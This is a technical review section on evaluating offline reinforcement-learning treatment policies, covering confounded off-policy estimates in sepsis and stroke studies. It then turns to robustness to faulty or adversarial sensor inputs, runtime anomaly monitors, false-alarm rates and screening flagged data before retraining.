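Agreement between estimators is weak evidence that their estimates are correct, because they all use the same records. In the earlier example of confounding by severity, 1,000 of 2,000 patients received a vasopressor. Most of those 1,000 were severely ill, but the records did not show this. The reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death. The table compares the estimated and true values of three policies.

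| Policy | Estimate from the records | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' decisions | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Treat nobody | 72 | 40 |
| Treat everybody | 27 | 55 |

WIS gives every untreated patient a weight of 2 and estimates the value of treating nobody as 72. FQE also gives 72, the average reward of the same untreated patients, and so would a doubly robust estimator. Splitting the records into training and test sets does not help, because severity is missing from both. A policy trained on these data would withhold the drug and cause more deaths, but every estimator would give it a far higher value than the clinicians' policy.

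*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes this problem as likely in MIMIC-III, because doctors probably relied on information that the database does not contain. Timing errors can similarly distort estimates. Frost and colleagues' retrospective estimates greatly overstated the value of policies trained on binned data.

One common check is to estimate the value of the clinicians' own policy and compare it with the actual outcomes. Lee and colleagues did this for mortality in their study of diuretics. Komorowski and colleagues generated 2.5 million virtual trajectories from the AI Clinician's model, which gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The close match is good evidence that the model reproduces past care, but a model can pass this check and still be badly wrong about a different policy, as in the table, where the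 estimate for the clinicians is exactly right.

### The dispute over giving no drugs

The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions of their model and used WIS to compare the clinicians' policy with a learned policy, a random policy and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues noticed that the policy of giving neither treatment scored higher than the clinicians' policy in most versions. Few doctors would accept that withholding both treatments from every sepsis patient is better than ordinary care, so Jeter and colleagues suspected a fault in the model or the evaluation.

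The critics argued that WIS gives almost no weight to patients whose treatment differed from the policy's recommendations. If a patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the clinicians' score but hardly affects the learned policy's score if that policy would have acted differently. A policy could therefore score well by disagreeing with clinicians in the hardest cases. In the critics' own attempt to reproduce the system, 40% of patients died, equivalent to a value of about 20. Their best learned policy scored 40, equivalent to 30% mortality, although it left one patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours.

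Komorowski and colleagues replied that a WIS estimate for the no-drug policy excludes everyone who received a drug, so it covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that this does not explain the score of their own policy, the AI Clinician, because it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. The clinicians' policy was closer to giving no drugs than the AI Clinician was, yet it had the lowest value of the three policies.

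The developers' explanation of the no-drug score is convincing, but it reveals a weakness in their evaluation. WIS should correct for the better health of untreated patients if the recorded state captures severity and some patients in every state go untreated. The implausible score suggests that at least one of these conditions did not hold. Missing information about severity could also affect the estimate for the AI Clinician, as could states where clinicians rarely took its recommended action.

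The difference between the AI Clinician and the no-drug policy rules out the simplest objection, that the system scored well by withholding treatment. It does not show that the score is accurate, since the few patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations could be unusual in some other way. Jeter and colleagues identified a possible bias but did not measure it in the original system. The developers agreed that the data allow little inference where two policies differ and acknowledged that WIS and its confidence intervals may be biased.

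Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value out of 500 also risks overestimating that value. If all the policies were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would be about three standard deviations too high. Testing the chosen policy on the separate eRI data avoids this problem but doesn't remove confounding that affects both databases.

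Later work supports the critics' general concern. *Position* (2024) describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied significantly with the evaluation measure and the definition of states, actions and rewards, and random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones. Scoring a few simple policies, such as no treatment and random treatment, is therefore an easy way to find a faulty evaluation.

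### A gain that depended on the reward

In Rhee's study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, FQE estimated a significant improvement that disappeared on closer examination. The main analysis includes 44,894 patients from a South Korean registry, with two decisions per patient and six possible drug strategies. Clinicians chose the most common strategy about 35 times as often as the rarest. The effective sample size for importance sampling was only 0.21% of the number of patients, so Rhee used FQE instead.

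The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6. Patients who arrive with a severe stroke tend to be more disabled later, whatever drugs they receive. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict disability from information recorded before treatment, then rewarded only the difference between actual and predicted disability. The table gives the estimated gain over clinicians.

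| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Disability, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability compared with its prediction | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both compared with predictions | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

With disability after one year, the same correction changed the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

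In theory, the correction should not have changed the learned policy's gain, because both policies start with the same patients and subtracting each patient's predicted disability changes both values equally. The drop suggests that FQE had credited the learned policy for differences between patients. However, the original gains were tiny (one point of disability is worth about 0.17), so chance may explain part of the change. Rhee also estimates that the correction absorbs about a quarter of the signal.

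A standard test for hidden confounding had shown no cause for concern. It calculates an E-value, which is how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an apparently very safe E-value of 18.37, but Rhee's approximate formula divides the gain by its standard error, so a trivial effect in a large dataset can have a high E-value. The test also does not cover the influence of recorded severity on the estimate through the reward.

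### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tested a learned policy for patients with septic shock who already receive norepinephrine and may need a second vasopressor, vasopressin. Every hour, the policy decides only whether to start vasopressin. They derived the policy from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and evaluated it in 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals, using three external datasets.

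| In the external datasets | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The rule's estimated reward under WIS was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule. This analysis is useful because it measures deaths directly instead of relying on the reward.

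However, the result was sensitive to how the researchers prepared the data and defined the reward.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care matched the rule |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pennsylvania data | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not significant |
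| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not significant |

The main result depends on the researchers' choice of one-hour steps. This is worrying because changing to two-hour steps alters only the format of the records. Longer steps do lose information about when treatment started, though, which could make a real benefit harder to detect.

*OVISS*, an appraisal on the intensive care review website The Bottom Line, criticizes the reward as arbitrary. Each hour of survival earned 1 point and death cost 20, with further points for improvements such as lower lactate. Without those further points, a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours would score the same as one who died there after 44. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, add that small rewards for short-term improvements can accumulate until they outweigh the penalty for death.

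The Bottom Line also objects that WIS gives too little weight to difficult cases, where the rule and the clinicians disagree. The published counts suggest this is a serious problem. In 2,362 patients, clinicians started vasopressin at some point and the rule also recommended starting it, but the two agreed on the hour in only 338 (14%). If these counts refer to the external datasets, care matched the rule throughout for about 850 of the 10,217 patients. In about 510 of those, clinicians never started vasopressin and the rule never recommended it.

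Murray and colleagues list important facts missing from the model, including antibiotics, culture results and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A team that treats infections quickly may also start vasopressin early, and its patients may survive because of the antibiotics. The OVISS researchers acknowledge this possibility, and *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* similarly warns that care matching its own learned policy may indicate better management in general.

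The E-value for OVISS was 1.46, so an unmeasured factor that raised both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by 46% could explain the whole association. By the same formula, increases of about 27% would be enough to make the association statistically insignificant. Two tests designed to expose false associations found none. In one, care that matched the rule did not predict whether patients died in odd or even hours. This makes some faults in the analysis less likely, but the test would not detect bias from missing antibiotic records, because that bias would not create a link with odd or even hours.

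Murray and colleagues also question the comparisons with simple rules, all of which did worse than clinicians. One rule started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, although, according to guidelines, some doctors start it at 0.25 to 0.5. A rule with a threshold of 0.25 would be a fairer comparison.

Finally, they consider the benefit larger than earlier randomised trials suggest. Those trials gave a relative risk of death of 0.95 for vasopressin and similar drugs, with a 95% interval of 0.87 to 1.04. But when deaths are common, an odds ratio is further from 1 than the relative risk for the same effect. At the roughly 40% mortality in the external datasets, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88 to 0.90, depending on the calculation. That range is just inside the trials' interval, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears.

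In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah sees OVISS as support for starting vasopressin early, as guidelines already advise, but not as evidence that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. The evidence justifies a trial of earlier vasopressin, but it is too sensitive to the researchers' choices to justify using the rule without one.

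### Which tests expose which errors?

Other tests can find errors that a retrospective estimate from the original hospital would miss.

| Test | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records from other hospitals | Local unit errors, charting habits and faulty monitors | Confounding or preparation errors common to all the datasets |
| Independent simulator | False transitions caused by binning or wrong timing | Anything the simulator's designers left out |
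| Silent running | Late, missing or mislabelled data in daily use | Whether the recommended treatment would help |
| Randomised trial | Harm from any error large enough to affect average outcomes | Which records caused the harm, and rare harms |

External datasets are most informative when hospitals record care differently. In OVISS, 57% of the Pennsylvania patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with only 1% of those in MIMIC-IV. Differences in recording may partly explain this gap, which would not be visible in a single database. Murray and colleagues also doubt that septic shock can be reliably identified in two of the external datasets. Consistent results across three databases are encouraging, but all three lack some of the same information.

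The size of the test set also matters. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained their steroid policy on data from 3,070 patients and tested it on only 372 from other hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues warn that retrospective results may not hold in new settings or after medical practice changes, so even a good external test can become outdated.

A simulator avoids the uncertainty of off-policy evaluation, but it can reproduce flaws in the records it was built from. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the *ICU-Sepsis* simulator from real intensive care records, and *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) identifies those records as MIMIC-III. If a drug looks harmful in MIMIC-III because sicker patients received it, it may look harmful in the simulator as well. *ICU-Sepsis* is therefore useful for comparing algorithms under known conditions, but it cannot confirm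 a treatment policy learned from the same database. The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator does not depend on the hospital records under test, so it could reveal the damage from binning.

### Silent running and randomised trials

In silent running, a policy receives hospital data and produces recommendations that do not affect treatment. This test can reveal that a laboratory result reaches the computer two hours after the blood is drawn, or that one ward's pumps send no data. To expose such problems, the system must store both when each event happened and when the information became available, as *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends.

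The AI Clinician has gone through early tests of this kind. Syfrah (2023), a website that reproduces trial registrations, describes a first study in which off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed the system's recommendations for batches of patient data. The plan for a second study was to run the system in real time beside patients in four London units, with 64 participants. Doctors would record whether each dose seemed appropriate and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. Researchers would also measure how often essential data were available and how often the system failed.

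The second study excluded patients who were not receiving full treatment or whom doctors did not expect to survive 24 hours. These exclusions help keep end-of-life care out of the evaluation, which matters because Ren and Liao found that FQE cannot detect a policy that has learned to copy treatment withdrawal. The entry dates from February 2023 and contains no results. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists another observational study of an AI sepsis tool from Imperial College London, with 15 planned participants. Studies of this size can reveal technical faults but are too small to show whether patients live longer.

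Expert approval is also limited evidence. Syfrah (2025) describes a randomised survey at the University of Pennsylvania, with a planned sample of 350 clinicians. Each clinician judges treatment recommendations for written cases of sepsis and lung failure, four from an AI system and four from real clinicians, and tries to tell which are which. The clinicians could notice a dangerous dose, but if the written case contains a false blood pressure reading, both they and the AI system may respond sensibly to the wrong number.

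Only a randomised trial directly compares outcomes under the policy and usual care without confounding by severity. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials of decision support, with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight improved some aspect of care, such as earlier recognition of deterioration, but only two reduced mortality. Those two tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system, so these results do not show that a learned dosing policy would save lives.

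A trial of such a policy would need about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. Even a trial that large could miss harm to a small share of patients. If bad records caused the policy to raise mortality from 40% to 60% in 2% of patients, overall mortality would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. Researchers would therefore also need to review individual recommendations and deaths.

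## How are faulty or manipulated inputs detected once a policy is running?

A policy that learned from accurate records and did well in a trial can still cause harm if a sensor reading is false. Developers can train the policy so that small errors barely change its actions, or run a separate monitor that raises an alarm when the policy's inputs look wrong. In simulations, the best monitors catch most sudden faults within about a dozen steps. But they often miss delayed readings, and where faults are rare, most of their alarms would be false.

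### The state-adversarial model

A policy chooses its actions from sensor readings, but their results depend on the true state. Suppose a policy starts a vasopressor when mean blood pressure falls below 65, and the monitor reads 66 when the true pressure is 63. The policy withholds the drug, which would be right at 66, and the patient goes untreated. A sensor fault or an attacker who tampers with live readings can cause this.

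*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced a mathematical description of this problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An imagined adversary replaces the true state s with a false observation ŝ, within a limit such as

|ŝ − s| ≤ ε for every measurement

The policy chooses its action from the observed state ŝ, but the next state depends on the true state s and that action. Any loss therefore comes from a poor choice of action, not from a change in the environment, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) points out. With ε = 3 mmHg, a true pressure of 63 mmHg can appear as anything from 60 to 66 mmHg.

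*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines the robustness gap as a policy's value with true observations minus its value under the worst observation errors allowed, which are limited to size ε. A policy with a value of 90 normally and 60 in the worst case has a gap of 30. The worst case also covers accidental errors within ε, but a stuck sensor can soon be wrong by much more than that.

A policy that remembers earlier observations can detect faulty or manipulated inputs more easily. If glucose was 120 a minute ago, a reading of 180 is suspicious, but a policy that receives only the latest reading cannot detect the jump. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that, in its model, an optimal policy that applies a fixed rule to each observation may not exist. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that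 a policy with memory can obtain more reward by detecting patterns in the manipulated observations.

### Training against false readings

In adversarial training, a second program learns which false observations do the most harm, and the policy learns to cope with them. The 2021 paper trains the two in turn. Another approach adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

κ × (largest difference between the action probabilities for s and for any allowed ŝ)

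Here κ sets the strength of the penalty. If a policy brakes with probability 0.9 in the true state and 0.6 after a small shift in the reading, the penalty pushes the two probabilities closer together. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) compares this method with its own for drones that must avoid one another. Both approaches need the true state during training. A simulator can supply it, but hospital records contain only the readings.

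Robust training can make a policy worse on normal inputs, because it also discourages reactions to small changes that are real. In the blood pressure example, a reading of 66 could mean a true pressure of 63. To treat everyone below 65, the policy must therefore give the drug at a reading of 66, even to patients whose pressure really is 66. A larger ε protects against larger errors but leads to more unnecessary treatment.

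The size of this drawback depends on the task, and the benefit is not guaranteed. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared two ordinary training methods with two robust ones on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Without disturbances, all four performed similarly, although one of the robust methods learned more slowly. When the observations contained random noise, PPO, one of the ordinary methods, did best. This may be because the robust methods had trained against forces on the machine rather than false observations, but they showed no clear advantage against randomly varying forces either.

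The duration of an error mattered more than its size. False observations lasting two steps had no effect on any of the controllers, even when the errors were very large. A repeating sawtooth error, which grows steadily and then drops back, quickly reduced every controller's reward to zero.

In medicine, a wrong input can come from the patient. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) simulates choosing insulin doses before meals when patients misjudge how much carbohydrate they will eat. Its method seeks a dose that keeps the result close to a target as the error grows, rather than the best dose for one assumed worst case. Each meal is a separate decision, so the problem is simpler than controlling an infusion over many hours.

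Some methods also guarantee a minimum performance. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) adds random noise to the observations so that a small shift in them changes the policy's average behaviour only slightly. The guarantee applies only if the combined size of the shifts over a whole run stays within a limit. If that size is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, a constant error of 1 unit over 100 steps counts as 10 units. A small but lasting calibration error could therefore exceed the limit.

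### Measuring how unusual an input is

A monitor can compare each new input with those the policy received in normal use. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the policy network's internal features, which are the outputs of its second-to-last layer:

1. They run the trained policy and record the features for each input. In their tests on Atari video games, they reduced 512 features to 50.
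2. They group the records by the action chosen. For each group, they calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which of them rise and fall together.
3. For a new input with features f, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance to each group, (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), and keep the smallest.
4. They flag the input if this distance exceeds a threshold. For 50 normally distributed features, a threshold of 67.5 should flag about 5% of normal inputs.

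The covariance matrix is needed because two values that are ordinary on their own can be very unlikely together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above their means, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.2, below the 5% threshold of 6.0 for two features. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the squared distance is 80.

Real features rarely follow an exact normal distribution, so setting the threshold from data is safer. Developers can score a separate set of non-anomalous inputs and choose the score that only 5%, or 0.1%, of them exceed.

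The table shows accuracy on the game Breakout. Half the test inputs were outliers, so guessing would score 50%. The robust version estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped records, which reduces the influence of extreme ones.

| Outliers | Standard distance | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Stronger random noise | 63.3% | 88.5% |
| Noise designed to mislead the policy | 95.3% | 92.6% |
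| Images from another game, Space Invaders | 50.3% | 89.0% |

The standard version could barely tell Breakout from a different game. The robust version did much better on most games, but on Asterix it also failed to recognize images from Space Invaders (46.4%). On the driving game Enduro, it scored 95.9% in five of six tests. A detector would get that score if it caught every outlier but also flagged 8.2% of normal images.

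Any such detector treats the data it was fitted on as normal. If a ward's blood pressure monitors read 10 mmHg too low throughout data collection, the detector will accept their readings and may raise an alarm when someone installs an accurate monitor.

### Were the early tests too easy?

Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) criticize the Atari tests in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that spotting an image from another game is ordinary image recognition, and that an attacker who can alter the observations and has full access to the policy network is unrealistic. The detector also checks each observation separately, although a policy's inputs form a sequence that its own actions influence. For example, a robot may drive over a shelf that someone has moved, and the fallen goods then block its way.

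They call for subtler anomalies that belong to the task, such as road workers, unfamiliar traffic signs or a car with weakened brakes. They also point out a conflict between robustness and detection. Developers often train policies to ignore irrelevant changes, but an operator may still need to know about a change that is irrelevant to driving, such as smoke from a forest fire. Whether such training makes anomalies harder to detect was an open question. The answer matters for monitors that use the policy's internal features, because a policy that ignores a change may also remove it from those features.

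Newer benchmarks address part of this criticism. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes faults that unfold over time, such as a stuck actuator or gradual wear, and lets the policy react to them. It also corrects a flaw in the usual scoring method, which compares a detector's scores before and after a fault. Many detectors' scores drift upwards during a run even when nothing is wrong, so this method counts drift as detection. The benchmark instead compares each score with one from the same moment in a matching run without the fault. With this change, one detector's result fell from 0.90 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

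### Comparing predictions with what happens

A monitor can also learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Suppose a car travels at 12 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second, its speed should be 11.7. If a stuck sensor still reads 12, the prediction error is 0.3. A distance-based monitor might fail to flag the reading, because 12 is an ordinary speed.

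A related method trains several prediction models and measures how much their predictions differ, which tends to increase in unfamiliar situations. But this score does not compare the predictions with the next observed reading. If all the models predict 11.7, the false reading of 12 does not raise the score at that step.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and three walking or running robots, with ten trained policies per task. A fault began one third of the way through each run. The main results cover four faults: random noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator.

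In the table, the ranking score is the probability that a reading taken after the fault looks more anomalous than one from the same moment in a fault-free run. The last column uses a separate threshold, which flags about 5% of normal readings.

| Detector | Ranking score | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, raw measurements | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 steps |
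| Disagreement among models | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 steps |
| Predicted against observed next state, one model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 12 steps |
| The same with several models (PEDM) | 0.917 | 22.0% | 13 steps |
| ACTI, the researchers' own method | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 steps |

ACTI uses one model to predict the next state and another to infer the current state from the next one. It flags unusual differences between how well the two models fit. A version without the backward model ranked readings about equally well and raised alarms two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

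Much of the improvement came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps. With medium-strength faults, averaging raised the ranking score from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 compared with 0.827 for PEDM.

Computing time also differs widely. ACTI needs less than 2 microseconds per transition. DEXTER, which extracts hundreds of features from recent readings, took up to 117 milliseconds in one task, longer than the 100-millisecond time step in the Waymo data. *DEEDEE* (2025) replaces those features with two simple statistics.

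The main results leave out delayed observations, which are some of the hardest faults to detect. The researchers reported them separately because they could not vary the strength of the delays in a controlled way in four of the six tasks. ACTI scored only about 0.68 on delays in two tasks. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the best detector for delays scored 0.697, and it flagged 85% of normal readings when set to catch 95% of delayed ones.

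Delays are hard to detect because each late reading was correct a moment earlier. The strong results for noise and missing readings may therefore not apply to a glucose monitor that lags by ten minutes. The benchmarks also simulate all these faults, most of them with simple formulas, so they still lack the road workers and unfamiliar signs that Müller and colleagues asked for.

### Predicting safety violations with SMARLA

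Some unusual inputs are harmless, and a familiar-looking situation can still end in a crash. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a monitor that predicts safety violations instead of checking whether inputs are normal. It uses only the policy's Q-values.

SMARLA first groups similar states. It divides each action's Q-value by a chosen width, rounds up, and groups states that have the same results for every action. With a width of 0.2, values of 0.45 and 0.55 both become 3. In a highway-driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups.

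A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns from labelled runs which groups tend to occur before a violation. During a new run, it estimates the probability of a violation at each step from the groups visited so far. SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 runs of each of three simple tasks. A violation meant leaving the permitted area in the first two tasks and colliding in the third.

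| Task | Violations predicted | Safe runs with a false alarm | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 of 901 | 104 steps |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 of 868 | 74 steps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 of 941 | 3 steps |

The highway task is the closest to real use and has the weakest results. SMARLA missed almost a third of the collisions, and its warnings came only three steps ahead on average. A stricter rule, which waits until the lower end of the interval passes 50%, removed all 11 false alarms in the pole task but shortened the average warning time to 83 steps.

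These tests measured unsafe behaviour, not sensor faults. SMARLA's Q-values come from the same inputs as the policy's actions, so if a false reading makes a dangerous situation look safe, the Q-values can look safe too. The forest also needs hundreds of recorded violations to learn from, which can be produced in a simulator but should not be produced in a hospital.

### Why most alarms are false

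Suppose one reading in 10,000 is anomalous, and a monitor detects 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings. Out of a million readings, 100 are anomalous.

| | Anomalous readings | Normal readings |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%. At the 12.8% false-alarm rate that ACTI needed for 95% detection, about one alarm in 1,350 would be real.

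At a false alarm rate of 1%, a car with ten readings per second would have 360 false alarms an hour, and a hospital unit that makes 1,200 dosing decisions a day would have about 12 a day. The hospital's number may be manageable, but staff may start to ignore the alarms if nearly all of them are false. Müller and colleagues list this problem, known as alert fatigue, among the reasons to keep false alarms low.

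SMARLA has the same difficulty, although it judges whole runs. In the highway test, 40 of its 86 alarms were correct, but 5.9% of the runs ended in a collision. If only one run in 1,000 ended in a collision and SMARLA's error rates stayed the same, about 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

Requiring several flagged readings in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If the detector's errors were independent, requiring three in a row would leave about one false alarm per million readings and still catch 86% of faults lasting exactly three readings. The real improvement is smaller because errors are not independent in practice. A bumpy road or a patient's coughing fit, for example, can make many successive readings unusual. The rule also misses faults that last only one reading, although such brief faults did no harm in Glossop's test.

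The alarm threshold can matter more than the choice of detector. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM ranked readings better than any other detector, but its threshold was the highest score in normal validation data. On average, its alarm came 272 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334.

### What should happen after an alarm?

The response depends on how much time there is. A detection delay of 11 steps lasts 1.1 seconds for a car with ten steps per second, and at 20 metres per second the car travels 22 metres in that time. For a dosing policy with hourly steps, the same delay lasts 11 hours, so the hospital needs a faster check, such as repeating a suspicious measurement before anyone changes the dose.

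| Response | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller | Fast systems that must keep running | It may use the same faulty sensor |
| Human review | Decisions that can wait a few minutes | The reviewer may see only the same false reading |
| Safe stop | Machines that are harmless when still | Stopping may itself be dangerous |

A fallback controller is usually simple and cautious, and it should rely on other sensors where possible. For example, a car whose camera has failed could slow down using radar alone. Frequent false alarms would make control switch back and forth, so the system should return to the learned policy only after readings have been normal for some time.

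A car can often stop at the roadside, but suddenly stopping a vasopressor could kill a patient. It is safer to continue the last dose a clinician confirmed, call for help and check the patient's blood pressure with a second device. A driver who takes over also needs time to understand the situation, and SMARLA's three-step warning on the highway may be too short.

Staff must then find out what went wrong, because a broken sensor, a weak actuator and a policy in an unfamiliar situation need different fixes. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) treats this as a separate research problem and provides benchmarks for it.

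### Screening flagged episodes before retraining

Developers often retrain a policy on data from its own use, which can let false readings into the training data. At the alarm rates above, deleting every flagged episode would remove about 105 normal readings for every anomalous one. Those normal readings would be the most unusual ones, including real emergencies, which are already scarce in the data.

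Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested automatic removal of outliers while a policy was still learning. They ran eight copies of a game at once, added outliers to four of them, and discarded a trajectory if the detector flagged at least half its states. This reduced the damage from outliers, but they warn that a detector can also exclude informative clean data. They therefore added a second detector, fitted to the flagged inputs, to check the first. The conditions were favourable because the first half of training contained no outliers.

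For hospital or vehicle data, people should review flagged episodes and sort them by cause:

- If a sensor was wrong, they should correct the reading from an independent source or remove every transition that contains it, including those where it appears only in the next state or the reward.
- If the event was real and the records are right, the episode should stay, since it may be one of the few examples of its kind.
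- If a fallback controller or a person took over, the log must name who chose each action. Otherwise, training may credit the policy with a recovery that someone else achieved.
- If someone may have tampered with the data, the episode should stay out of training until an investigation is complete, along with other data from the same source.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged episodes, because delayed readings and small constant errors often raise no alarm. Developers should screen the data they use to refit the monitor in the same way, because a monitor refitted on unreviewed data can learn to treat a persistent fault as normal.
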